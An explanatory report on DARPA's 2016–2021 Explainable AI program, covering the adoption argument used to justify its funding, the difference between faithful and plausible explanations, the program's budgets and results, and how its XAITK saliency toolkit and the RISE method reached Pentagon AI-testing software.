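# Explainable AI funding justified by adoption, 2016 to 2022: what it produced and what it predicts

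## What is explainable AI, and why was it expected to speed adoption?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making an AI system's outputs understandable to people. For example, when software recommends refusing a loan, the loan officer usually sees only the recommendation and perhaps a score. XAI tries to add the reasons. The field overlaps with interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs. One branch of interpretability, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal components and computations that cause a model's behaviour.

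DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, drew up a program called Explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). The agency's definition, given by Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, was that an explainable system should give a human user its rationale, make its strengths and weaknesses clear, and convey how it will behave in future. DARPA justified the work by promising that people would use AI systems, and use them well, once they could understand them.

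### Why a trained network is hard to explain

Older AI systems had less of this problem. Programmers wrote explicit rules, and the system could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the program, says these systems cost too much to build and broke down on the complexities of the real world. David Gunning, the program's manager, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that people "could never quite specify knowledge in the right way". Machine learning got around this by letting the computer build its own internal representation from data, which worked better but made its conclusions harder to explain.

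A neural network contains no written rules. It takes a list of numbers $x$ (an applicant's income, her missed payments, her postcode in coded form) and passes them through layers. Each layer computes

$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

where $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ is a list of offsets and $f$ is some simple bend, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The next layer does the same thing to $h$, and the last one produces the score. Training starts from random weights and nudges them, over and over, in whichever direction reduces the error on past examples. Nobody decides what any single weight should stand for.

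A small network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each, and one output has 12,301 weights and offsets. Anyone who has the file can recompute every step, but the steps don't correspond to reasons. Every unit in the first layer mixes all 20 inputs, and every unit in the second mixes those 100 mixtures. Because the units are nonlinear, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so extra income might raise one applicant's score and leave another's unchanged. A complete printout of the calculation would be a correct account of the decision but useless to the loan officer. Large language models have the same problem, with billions of weights.

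Even the old rule-based programs had this problem to some degree. Gunning and Aha point out that a summary of a system's inner workings did not give users enough to understand it. An explanation has to leave things out, and what it can safely leave out depends on who is reading and what they want to know. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed the questions he thought a user would have, including why the system did one thing and not another, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

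### Simple models, and explanations after the fact

An alternative to using an opaque model is to use an inherently interpretable one, which is simple enough that a person can follow its calculation, so the model serves as its own explanation. Examples include a short decision tree and a points table on which a loan applicant gets three points for a steady job and two for savings, loses one for each missed payment, and needs four to get the loan.

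The usual objection is that more explainable models are less accurate. DARPA described an "inherent tension" between predictive performance and explainability, with deep learning (networks of many layers) at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. Gunning drew this as a graph, but he marked its explainability axis "notional", so the graph illustrates the belief and isn't evidence for it.

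Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, raise a different concern, that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that weights some words more heavily than others. Some researchers considered attention weights interpretable by design, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning.

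The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which somebody computes for a model after training, without changing the model. They might alter the inputs and record how the output changes. This approach is attractive because a bank can keep the model it already has. But the explanation is separate from the model and can describe it wrongly. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls explanations simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of a model's internal workings. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that because an approximation loses information, the explanation will not match the model on some inputs.

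Many post-hoc methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to an output. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the explanation is a list of numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$. An applicant refused credit might see scores of −0.40 for missed payments, −0.15 for income and +0.05 for savings. The crudest method is to remove one input, record how much the model's output changes, then restore that input and repeat with the next. When the input is an image, the features are its pixels, and the scores form a heat map over the picture called a saliency map. If a classifier labels a photograph "truck", the map might highlight the wheels. It might also highlight the road, which would suggest to the developer that the classifier may be relying on the background.

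Scoring each input separately is a strong simplification because it leaves out how inputs combine. Suppose a model refuses applicants only when their income is low *and* their account is new. Neither fact alone leads to a refusal, and a list of separate scores cannot show that the combination does. Sun describes the same gap in fact-checking, where the model's verdict may depend on a name in the claim matching a name in the evidence, which separate scores for the two words do not show.

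### Faithful, or merely plausible

Suppose a bank's model decides loan applications almost entirely by postcode. It refuses an applicant whom it would have approved with a different postcode, though doubling her income would have made no difference. The explanation shown to the loan officer nonetheless gives low income as the main reason, and both the officer and the applicant find this sensible.

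An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it seems convincing to a person, without being faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model computed. If a model refuses an applicant because of their postcode but the explanation cites income, the applicant may take a second job, apply again and get the same refusal. An auditor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood will find only reasons about income. The faithful explanation, "postcode", looks much worse, and the officer using the model would justifiably trust it less.

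*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing about the model's prediction, whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful, so *plausible* here does not mean *probably true*. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

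Asking people whether they like an explanation therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg note, people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Researchers can instead treat a heat map or a list of scores as a claim about the model and test it. In an erasure test, they delete the inputs with the highest scores and check whether the decision changes, or delete those with the lowest scores and check that it doesn't. In the postcode model, blanking out income does not change the refusal, so the explanation that cited income fails the test.

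An explanation that improves human decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model got its answer. Sun likewise treats "utility" as a quality separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

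Faithfulness is still a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can find a counterexample to any method, and they would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

DARPA's call was looser about the distinction. It suggested that bidders could use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, which, read literally, invites the income story. Gunning proposed to judge explanations by user satisfaction, the user's mental model of the system, task performance and appropriate trust, with the correction of errors as an extra. His list has no separate measure of whether the explanation matches the computation. The mental-model tests would still catch some failures, because they include asking the user to predict what the system will do next, and an officer who believes the income story would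 predict badly.

### The adoption argument

The adoption argument is that explanation research deserves funding because explanations will lead people to use AI systems, and to use them well. It was already being made when DARPA launched its explainable AI program. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* reported the agency's view that people won't make full use of AI until they trust it not to fail.

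The clearest statement of this expectation is in DARPA's budget justifications. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017), which lists the program under its new name after Understanding Machine Intelligence, says that for developers, users and senior leaders to "feel confident enough to deploy and use" AI systems, those systems must be able to explain their rationale in a way that military users can understand and trust. The same sentence reappears in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) and *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). After the program ended, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's operational test office, made a similar claim, tying the effectiveness of autonomous systems to their ability to explain themselves.

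The budget sentence treats explanation as necessary for confidence, not just helpful, but the program's entries in the three budgets give no example of a good system that went unused because it lacked explanations. The call for proposals was aimed at end users who depend on a system's output. The budget sentence adds developers and senior leaders, who may want quite different things. For example, a general deciding whether to field a drone might care more about its test record than about why it made a particular turn.

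Taken apart, the argument makes four claims, and evidence could count against each of them.

1. **Opacity keeps useful systems out of use.** To test this, look at systems that performed well and that organisations declined to use, and find out why. Cost, legal liability or plain unreliability might explain the refusal instead. Nextgov's wording shows how easily these run together: trust that a system won't fail could come from an explanation, but it could also come from a long run of successful trials.

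2. **Research can produce faithful explanations.** Erasure tests and their relatives bear on this. User ratings do not.

3. **People who see these explanations will rely on AI more appropriately.** Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong; over-reliance is accepting wrong advice. The test is an experiment that compares people who have explanations with people who don't.

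4. **Deployed systems will take up the funded methods.** DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the program's web page, promises a final library of software tools, available for "transition into defense or commercial applications". Transition is DARPA's word for the passing of a research product to an organisation that will maintain or use it. Here the evidence is a trail from a grant to a working product.

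Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Explanations might be faithful but have no effect on adoption, because opacity was never the obstacle. The punctuation example shows that false explanations could still help people rely on a system more appropriately. Industry could also adopt explanation methods enthusiastically without taking any of them from the funded projects.

Two goals in the argument, more use and better use, can also conflict. If a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, an officer who accepts all of its advice will be right 80 times. To do better, she has to reject some of the 20 errors, which means using the model's advice less often. An explanation that persuades her to accept everything maximises use but leaves her with all of the model's mistakes. DARPA's phrase "appropriately trust" allows for rejecting bad advice, but "feel confident enough to deploy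 and use" does not appear to.

### Four levels of adoption

"Adoption" can mean anything from a file on a server to a change in who gets a loan. Four levels keep these meanings apart.

| Level | In the loan example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Available as software | A university team publishes a tool that computes feature attributions | A public release that runs |
| Used by developers | The bank's engineers run the tool while debugging the model | Interviews, surveys, code that calls the tool |
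| Shown to users of a deployed system | Loan officers see the attributions beside live decisions | Product documents, or the screen itself |
| Shown to improve decisions | Officers with the attributions make better lending decisions than officers without them | A controlled comparison |

The order is only approximate. A laboratory experiment can show that a prototype improves decisions before any bank has installed it, but somebody still has to show that the result holds with real officers and real workloads. Gunning and Aha describe such experiments for the XAI program, in which people would do a task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary system that cannot explain itself.

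A download count belongs near the bottom of the table because it records only that computers fetched a package. One engineer may fetch it fifty times, or an automated build may fetch it every night. Some downloads lead to real use by developers, and a large count is decent evidence that developers are interested, but it doesn't show whether a loan officer ever saw an explanation or what she did next. Showing that explanations improved decisions requires a comparison group doing the same task and some way of knowing which decisions were right, and download counts provide neither. A tool that wrongly attributed the postcode model's refusals to income would add to the count just as a faithful one would.

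## What did DARPA pay for, and what did it get?

DARPA opened the XAI program to bidders on 10 August 2016, with proposals due by 1 November and a nominal start date of 1 May 2017. Gunning's call for proposals excluded research that would mainly make incremental improvements to existing practice. DARPA offered contracts and cooperative agreements but no grants, and the winners had to deliver prototypes, software, a psychological model of explanation and many reports. These deliverables are specific enough to check against what DARPA had received when the program ended in 2021.

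### What the call asked for

DARPA wanted two kinds of team. Each developer team would build a complete explainable system, consisting of a machine learning model and an "explanation interface", the screen or dialogue through which a user gets the explanation and can ask for more. A psychology team would work out what makes an explanation effective and advise everyone else. DARPA reserved evaluation for a government body, and the Naval Research Laboratory took it on.

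Gunning and Aha describe eleven developer teams, seven led by universities and four by companies or research institutes. Five of the teams worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy, and three on both of the program's problem areas. DARPA gave the psychology work to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC).

In data analytics, software flags items in large amounts of video, images and text, and an intelligence analyst decides which ones to pursue. Many of the flags are false alarms, and the analyst also has to notice if the software gets worse as the data change. In autonomy, software learns by trial and reward to control a simulated vehicle or other agent, and a test operator has to decide which missions to give it. Gunning chose these areas because they paired two branches of machine learning with two jobs the military cared about.

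The teams' first test problems were often very unlike either job. Charles River Analytics, a research company, explained software that played the Atari game Amidar. Oregon State University built its own strategy game, and the University of Texas at Dallas used captioned cooking videos. The Palo Alto Research Center's problem was more similar, a simulated drone that it planned to test with drone operators and analysts. Games and public data sets are sensible starting points because the right answers are easy to check, but success with cooking videos is weak evidence that a system would work for an analyst.

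The call set out two phases. For the first 18 months, the teams would demonstrate their systems on problems they chose. For the next 30 months, they would work on common problems set by the evaluator, who would provide training data and a description of the task. Each team would train its model and attach its interface, and people would then do the task while viewing the system's decisions and explanations. The evaluator would measure the model's accuracy and how much the explanations helped, and would also test existing machine learning techniques with a basic interface as a baseline.

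### Three strategies and an assumed trade-off

Gunning suggested three technical strategies, though bidders could combine them or propose something else.

Deep explanation changes a deep network's design or training so that parts of it correspond to things people can name. The defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. If those neurons were active when the network labelled a photograph, the system could write that the object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. The call also suggested training a second network to write the explanations, much as networks learn to caption pictures, without working out what the original network's units stood for. This is riskier because the second network could learn that people justify "bicycle" by mentioning handlebars, and give that explanation even when the original network had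 relied on the cycle lane in the photograph.

The interpretable-models strategy starts with a readable model instead of an opaque network and tries to make it more accurate. One of the call's examples was Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that learns a short ordered list of if-then rules from data. For loans, the list might begin "if there are more than two missed payments, refuse; otherwise, if savings exceed $5,000, approve". The Dallas team worked on a family of probabilistic models that includes decision trees.

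Model induction explains an existing model without changing it. Software feeds the model many inputs, records the outputs and fits a simpler model that imitates it. Suppose a bank uses an opaque model to classify 1,000 loan applications, and a small decision tree gives the same result for 940 of them. The tree is readable, but for the other 60 applicants it explains a decision that the model didn't make. Even for the 940, the tree may produce the same result in a different way. The call's example of this strategy was a tool that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had described in 2016, before DARPA had paid any XAI team. Charles River's approach was more experimental. It added and removed concepts that a user would recognise, recorded how the model's behaviour changed, and built a causal model from the results.

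DARPA funded this range of approaches because it assumed that accuracy trades off against explainability. Deep explanation aims to make accurate neural networks easier to explain, while work on interpretable models aims to improve the accuracy of models people can already understand. A developer could then choose the balance of accuracy and explainability that the job required. If an interpretable model is as accurate as a neural network on some task, the assumption is false for that task and the interpretable model is the better choice.

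The evaluation plan could have tested the assumption. With every system working on the same problem, the evaluator would have had an accuracy score and an explanation score for each one, enough to replace the program's "notional" graph with measured data.

### What it cost

DARPA's budget documents give an amount for each fiscal year, which runs from October to September. In the February 2018 budget, the 2017 figure was for a completed year, the 2018 figure was for the year under way, and the 2019 figure was a request. In the March 2019 budget, the corresponding years were 2018, 2019 and 2020.

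| Fiscal year | Earlier figure | Latest figure | What the latest figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | $11.090 million | Amount reported after the year closed |
| 2018 | $18.446 million (year still running) | $17.446 million | Amount reported after the year closed |
| 2019 | $22.000 million (request) | $18.830 million | Amount listed while the year was still running |
| 2020 | – | $26.050 million | Request |

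The two closed years total $28.5 million. Adding 2019 gives $47.4 million, and adding the 2020 request gives $73.4 million, but what DARPA requests and what it gets can differ a lot. It requested $22.0 million for 2019 and a year later listed $18.8 million, about 14 percent less. The March 2019 budget also came too early to include a final figure for 2020 or any program figure for 2021, when XAI was due to run for roughly another eight months. So $73 million is a fair guess at the program's scale, but these documents don't establish its final cost.

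XAI received about a quarter of the money in its part of DARPA's budget in 2018 and 2019, but it was a small part of the agency's total AI spending. In slides from March, Highnam (2021), then DARPA's acting director, put the agency's AI Next campaign at $2 billion over five years and named XAI as its example of work on explainability.

DARPA also funded Assured Autonomy, which it called "an outgrowth from the Explainable Artificial Intelligence program". The program aimed to develop ways to guarantee that learning systems would stay within safe limits, and DARPA promised that this would let the military deploy autonomous systems faster. It received $15.7 million in 2018, almost as much as XAI. DARPA was therefore funding a second way to earn people's trust, through proofs and tests rather than explanations.

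### What DARPA received

The program's managers and its lead evaluator published their retrospective in 2021. The table sets the main promises beside what they reported.

| Promised in 2016 | Reported in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Common test problems for all developers in the second phase | Dropped in favour of varied problems |
| A computational model that predicts how effective an explanation will be | Not achieved; the psychology team produced a literature survey and descriptive models |
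| Tests on people, with participants and data analysis supplied by the government evaluator | User studies with about 12,700 participants, designed and run by the program's researchers |
| Metrics for the effectiveness of explanations | Categories of measurement, plus a scoring system for the design of user studies |
| Software libraries and toolkits | A public toolkit of code, papers, reports and lessons learned |

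Of these changes, dropping the common problems probably did the most damage. The managers thought they would learn more by exploring many approaches across many domains. This was reasonable, since an agent that plays a strategy game and a program that sorts news stories have little in common, and a single test might have favoured whichever team it happened to suit. But Gunning had asked bidders for general problems to avoid "a unique, tailored problem for each research project". The change also appears in the budgets. In February 2018 DARPA planned to define "a set of common test problems" during fiscal 2019. A year later the corresponding line no longer had the word "common".

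Without shared problems, nobody can compare results across teams. Suppose one team's explanations raise people's scores by 10 points when they predict a game agent's next move, and another team's raise scores by 3 points when people check labels on a cooking video. The first method might be better, or the game might just be easier to explain. Each team could still compare people's performance with and without explanations, as Gunning and Aha had planned. DARPA could learn from this whether a particular explanation helped with a particular task, but not which of the eleven approaches deserved more money.

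The computational model was the clearest failure. Gunning wanted software that would take in facts about an explanation and predict how well it would work, and he wanted the psychology team to check those predictions against the developers' results every year. With such a model, a developer who had twenty designs for an explanation could test on people only the two predicted to work best. In 2021 the managers called developing such models "a bridge too far".

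IHMC produced a descriptive model in its place. As Gunning and Aha present it, an explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, which may help or hurt the user's performance, and both the mental model and the performance affect whether the user trusts the system appropriately. Each step has something to measure, such as how well the user can predict the system's next decision. Researchers can use the model to decide what to test, but not to estimate the result, so the developer with twenty designs still has to recruit people to test all of them. In its March 2019 budget, DARPA still promised a "computational model" with growing powers of prediction, but by that summer the program's published schedule had replaced that term with "theoretical model".

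The user studies are the most substantial result DARPA got. Of the 12,700 participants, about 1,900 had a researcher guiding them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85 percent, worked alone on services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Gunning had expected to use both groups, with frequent cheap tests on Mechanical Turk and more demanding ones about once a year. But DARPA meant the program for people such as intelligence analysts, who have much more at stake and usually much more expertise than someone spending ten minutes on a task for a few dollars. The number of participants also measures only how much testing took place, since a study with a thousand participants can find that an explanation made no difference.

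Under the original plan, the evaluator would supply the second phase's test data, problem definitions, participants and analysis. Instead, the program's researchers designed and ran the studies of their own techniques, so they could have picked tasks that made their explanations look good, even without meaning to.

The Naval Research Laboratory's explanation scoring system was a partial remedy. Despite its name, it scores the design of a user study. Reviewers look at the task, the participants, the hypothesis, the explanations and their interface, and how researchers collect and analyse the data. A study could earn an excellent score even if it found that the explanations were useless. The system should work this way, because the quality of a test doesn't depend on its result, but a high score is therefore no evidence that an explanation was faithful or helped anyone.

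The program delivered software, but in a looser form than the call had described. Gunning wanted an open "plug-and-play architecture" in which developers could add, remove and swap components. DARPA (2020) was still promising its library of tools on the program's web page. The managers put the program's output on a public website, XAITK, and described it as a collection of code, papers, reports and lessons. That meets the lowest level of adoption, availability as software, but doesn't show whether anyone used it.

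### What the managers concluded

Four people who had worked on the program wrote the retrospective. David Gunning created the program and ran it until 2019, when Matt Turek took over. Eric Vorm led the evaluation and the development of the scoring system, and Jennifer Wang gave DARPA technical support as a contractor. They published the article as an editorial and stated that they had not created or analysed any new data for it.

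Managers have little reason to invent failures, so their admissions about the computational model and the common problems are probably safe to accept. Their claims of success need support from the underlying studies.

Their firmest conclusion was that the program had "demonstrated definitively" the importance of carefully designed user studies. That's a useful lesson about how to find out whether explanations work, but DARPA had promised explanations that worked. They also reported that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction.

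The managers found no universal solution. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and the managers thought that a system able to adapt its explanations in this way was still well beyond the state of the art. If developers, users and senior leaders each need their own explanation, one that works for one group may do little to help the others.

The managers were also struck by the Berkeley team's finding that users trusted a system more when it could take their advice than when it only explained itself. This slightly weakens the adoption argument for funding explanations, because an agency that wants trust might do better buying a system that users can correct. However, users may trust a system more without trusting it appropriately.

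Finally, they credited XAI with stimulating research inside and outside the program. It probably did, since it paid twelve teams for four years, but the size of the effect is much harder to judge. The call cites explanation methods that other researchers had already developed, and interest was growing along with deep learning, so some of the later work would have happened anyway.

### Does training for explanation make a model more accurate?

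The managers' most surprising conclusion bears on the trade-off that DARPA had assumed. They wrote that they had found evidence that explainability can improve performance, by which they meant the performance of the model itself. Their account of why is an intuition about training. An ordinary network learns only from errors in its answers. A network that also has to produce explanations can learn from errors in those too, so its training might minimise

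$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{explanation}}$$

where $L_{\text{answer}}$ measures how wrong the answers are, $L_{\text{explanation}}$ measures how far the explanations are from the ones the developers wanted, and $\lambda$ sets how much the explanations count. Both terms adjust the weights that the two tasks share.

This could help if, for example, nearly all the bicycles in a set of training photographs are in cycle lanes. A network trained only on answers can do well by recognising the lane, and then fail on a bicycle in a kitchen. If it must also mention wheels and handlebars, and point to them, it is more likely to learn to represent those parts, which the bicycle in the kitchen also has.

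The passage in the retrospective claiming that explainability "can" improve performance cites no experiment and gives no figures. The managers acknowledged that the effect may not hold in every case and that much work remained to establish when it does. A single good example would be enough to make the claim true, so a developer can't learn from it how often to expect a gain or how large it would be.

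Even a clear gain would need careful interpretation, because explanations written by people are extra training data. If a developer pays people to annotate 10,000 photographs with reasons and accuracy rises, spending the same money on more labelled photographs might have raised it just as much. A fair experiment would train one network on the explanations and another on ordinary labels that cost the same to collect, then test both on new photographs.

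A gain of this kind also wouldn't settle the trade-off that Gunning described in 2016, which was between different kinds of model, such as deep networks and decision trees. The managers' later claim seems to compare a model trained to explain itself with one that was not. Both could be true if, for example, explanation training took a deep network from 90 to 92 percent accuracy while a readable decision tree stayed at 85 on the same task. To find out whether the gap between networks and trees is real, and on which tasks, researchers have to run both on the same problem. DARPA gave up that comparison when it dropped the common tests.

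Higher accuracy also doesn't make the explanations faithful. When developers use human explanations as the target, $L_{\text{explanation}}$ falls as the system's output gets closer to what a person would write, so training directly rewards plausibility. The network could learn better features from this training and answer more questions correctly, yet still write "because it has handlebars" about a bicycle it recognised from the lane.

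## Did publicly funded explanation research reach deployed systems?

XAITK, the XAI program's public toolkit, has the best-documented route from DARPA into the rest of the Defense Department. Kitware, a software company that had worked in the program since 2017, built the first version during a one-year follow-on. The department's AI office then paid Kitware to integrate it into a collection of tools for testing AI models, and XAITK was still in that collection in 2026. It is much less clear whether any test team has used it on a real military system. Most of this account comes from Kitware, which has a financial interest in winning more contracts.

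### From DARPA to the Pentagon's testers

With XAITK, Kitware aimed to collect the results of the four-year program in one public repository and to find companies and government bodies that would use them. The repository covers many kinds of research, but only one package went further: xaitk-saliency, which draws saliency maps. In 2021 Kitware entered it in a software competition, where it got an honorable mention. Around then, Kitware was also talking with the Joint AI Center, then the Defense Department's AI office, about possibly using the package in the center's testing.

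In December 2021 the deputy secretary of defense ordered the creation of a successor to the center, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The successor, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), planned shared testing software called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). CDAO's 2022 slides, *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, list "explainable and interpretable AI" as one of eight topics in algorithmic testing, along with others such as adversarial attacks and cybersecurity scanning.

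The money came in two contracts. Kitware (2023) announced the first, worth $1.7 million, under a headline about its "leadership in explainable AI", but the announcement described software that generates synthetic images as if the camera's settings had changed. A tester could use it to see whether a small change in a satellite's focal length makes a model miss objects. This tests the model's robustness but doesn't explain how it makes decisions. The second contract, which Kitware (2024) put at $2.2 million, covered both XAITK and a robustness toolkit called NRTK.

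The documentation for XAITK's JATIC extension credits a CDAO contract, so some CDAO money reached the explanation software. Kitware's announcements don't give separate amounts for the two toolkits. Even if XAITK had received all $3.9 million, that would be about 8 percent of the $47.4 million that DARPA's budgets list for the XAI program's first three years.

Much of the work went into making software compatible. JATIC's tools come from different developers, so they need a common format for models and data. XAITK's *JATIC*, a set of developers' notes, describes two options for software that detects objects in images. The developers could rewrite XAITK's own interface to match the common format, which would break existing applications, or write a wrapper to translate between the two. They chose the wrapper. Image classifiers were harder to adapt because some returned data in a different format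 from the one they had received. The developers warned that the tools would probably work together less well if each had to handle such conversions itself. The first release of the extension, XAITK's *v0.2.0*, was a "placeholder" with a few example notebooks.

CDAO had set out to pay for this kind of work. Its *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) describes JATIC's job as bringing existing testing work into the department by making it more mature and easier to use, and lists XAITK as one of eleven tools.

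### How RISE explains a model from the outside

The XAI program also partly funded RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), the best-known method in xaitk-saliency. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko developed it at Boston University and described it in *RISE* (2018). Hu, Tunison and colleagues confirm in *Xaitk-Saliency* (2023) that Kitware's package implements it. The package also includes a version for object detectors, as well as older work such as an occlusion method that other researchers published in 2014, before the program existed.

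RISE needs only a model's inputs and outputs. This suits a tester who has received a finished model from a contractor and may not be able to inspect its weights. The software hides random parts of an image, records the model's score for the masked copy, and repeats this many times. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high. For an image $I$, a model $f$ and $N$ random masks, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

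$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $M_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $i$ keeps the pixel and 0 if it hides it, $I \odot M_i$ is the masked image, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the chance that a mask keeps any given pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a simpler reading: if one ignores the soft edges of the masks, a pixel's importance is the model's average score when that pixel is visible.

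Suppose a photograph of a truck has only three regions, and the software draws four masks, each of which keeps any given region with probability one half.

| Regions left visible | Model's score for "truck" |
|---|---|
| Wheels and road | 0.9 |
| Wheels and sky | 0.7 |
| Road and sky | 0.2 |
| None | 0.0 |

The wheels are visible in the first two copies, so their importance is (0.9 + 0.7) / (4 × 0.5) = 0.80. By the same calculation, the road gets 0.55 and the sky 0.45. The average score over all four copies is also 0.45, so showing the sky made no difference on average, while showing the road helped the model a little. Because an irrelevant region doesn't score zero in RISE, a user has to read the map by comparing regions.

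An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and therefore $2^{50,176}$ possible masks, far too many to sample well. Masking isolated pixels can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. Petsiuk and colleagues instead draw a small random grid, enlarge it to the size of the image with blurred edges, and shift it by a random amount. A grid of 7 by 7 cells still has about 560 trillion possible patterns, but each hides whole patches, so a modest sample is more informative. The model must run again for every mask, and Hu and colleagues' example code for the object-detection version uses 500 masks.

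In one example in *RISE*, a classifier reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map showed that the model had correctly identified the white sheep but classified the black one as a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. A developer could respond by adding more.

They also proposed a way to check the maps, which the XAI program's list of measures had lacked. Their deletion test, a graded erasure test, removes pixels from most to least important and tracks the model's score. If the map is right, the score should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and the score should rise early. Neither test penalizes a map for highlighting the road behind a car if the model used the road.

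The tests also have weaknesses. Replacing pixels can create new evidence. For example, if the pixels added to a blank background happen to form an oval, the model may detect a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues reduce this problem by starting the insertion test from a blurred image, but their deletion test still replaces pixels with a constant value. RISE also builds its maps by masking pixels, which gives it some advantage in a test that masks pixels. In their experiments, RISE matched or beat other methods, including some with access to the network's internals.

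### Who has used the toolkit?

Hu and colleagues, who all work at Kitware, describe their main users as data scientists, researchers and machine learning practitioners. Their two worked examples use public data sets. In the first, they compared two publicly available object detectors on VisDrone, a collection of about 10,000 aerial images, and found similar accuracy (30.8 and 25.9 on a standard measure). The saliency maps suggested that one detector relied on pedestrians' heads and feet and the other on their torsos.

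They motivated this comparison with two imaginary aircraft detectors, one of which has learned to look for the aircraft's shadow. A map that exposed this would be a good reason to reject that detector. It's much harder to know what to do about heads and torsos, because neither is obviously wrong, and Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether map quality predicts how well a model will generalise. The example therefore shows that the software can find differences between models, but not that a tester who had the maps would choose the better model.

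The second example is surveillance software that tracks a person from one camera to another and can confuse people who look alike. The maps highlighted differences such as shirts and shoes. Hu and colleagues checked them with the deletion and insertion tests, using random maps for comparison, and concluded that the maps could help people avoid false matches. But those tests measure how pixels affect a classifier. Supporting the conclusion would require giving the maps to people who match faces and clothing professionally and counting their mistakes.

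There is even less evidence of use inside the Defense Department. The announcement of the $2.2 million contract describes what the tools are "poised" to do. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) lists wider adoption by the department's users and a move into "more operational environments" as aims for the following year. Neither document names a test team, counts users or describes a decision that a saliency map changed. These omissions are weak evidence against use, because a team working on classified systems might well use XAITK without anyone announcing it.

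CDAO's 2024 slides, a source independent of the contractor, confirm that the office had the toolkit and offered its tools to anyone with a military or other government email address. The main problems they list for JATIC to solve are testers' limited knowledge of AI, the difficulty of scaling tools across the department, and a shortage of tools for realistic conditions. They don't list a shortage of explanations. The office reported "widespread interest" in shared testing infrastructure, and XAITK seems to have been distributed as one component of something people wanted mostly for reasons other than explanation.

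OpenTeams has built on Kitware's XAITK toolkit, which is some evidence of use by other developers. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation* describes an interface that lets testers run JATIC tools without learning each one, and includes XAITK among the tools for evaluating models. But OpenTeams built Checkmaite to bring all the JATIC tools together, so it didn't independently choose XAITK over its competitors. That puts XAITK at the low end of the second level of adoption.

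It may never reach the third level by this route. DARPA had promised explanations for analysts and operators who depend on a system's output. JATIC is for people who test a model before it reaches those users, and CDAO has a separate framework for testing whether a system helps its users make decisions. A tester might use a saliency map to find that a detector relies on shadows, then have the developers fix it. Users would get a better detector, but no explanations. That would be a real benefit of the XAI program, but not the one described in DARPA's budget sentence.

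### The toolkit in 2026

Unlike many research prototypes, XAITK has remained available after the program that funded it ended. In May 2026, the Checkmaite documentation still listed JATIC's funding period as fiscal years 2023 to 2029. In July, CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* web page still listed JATIC as a resource, and Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* page still offered XAITK. According to NRTK's documentation, NRTK had matured enough that its developers had moved the functions of its separate JATIC package into the main package and were retiring the separate one.

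JATIC began with image classification and object detection, but Kitware is now developing another toolkit for generative AI. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that defense and intelligence agencies were looking for an integrated system for evaluating AI that would run in unclassified, classified and disconnected settings, which suggests that JATIC did not meet all their needs. CDAO has also moved down the hierarchy and is now under the department's chief technology officer. Some analysts warned that this could bury its work, but Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had let the office move faster.

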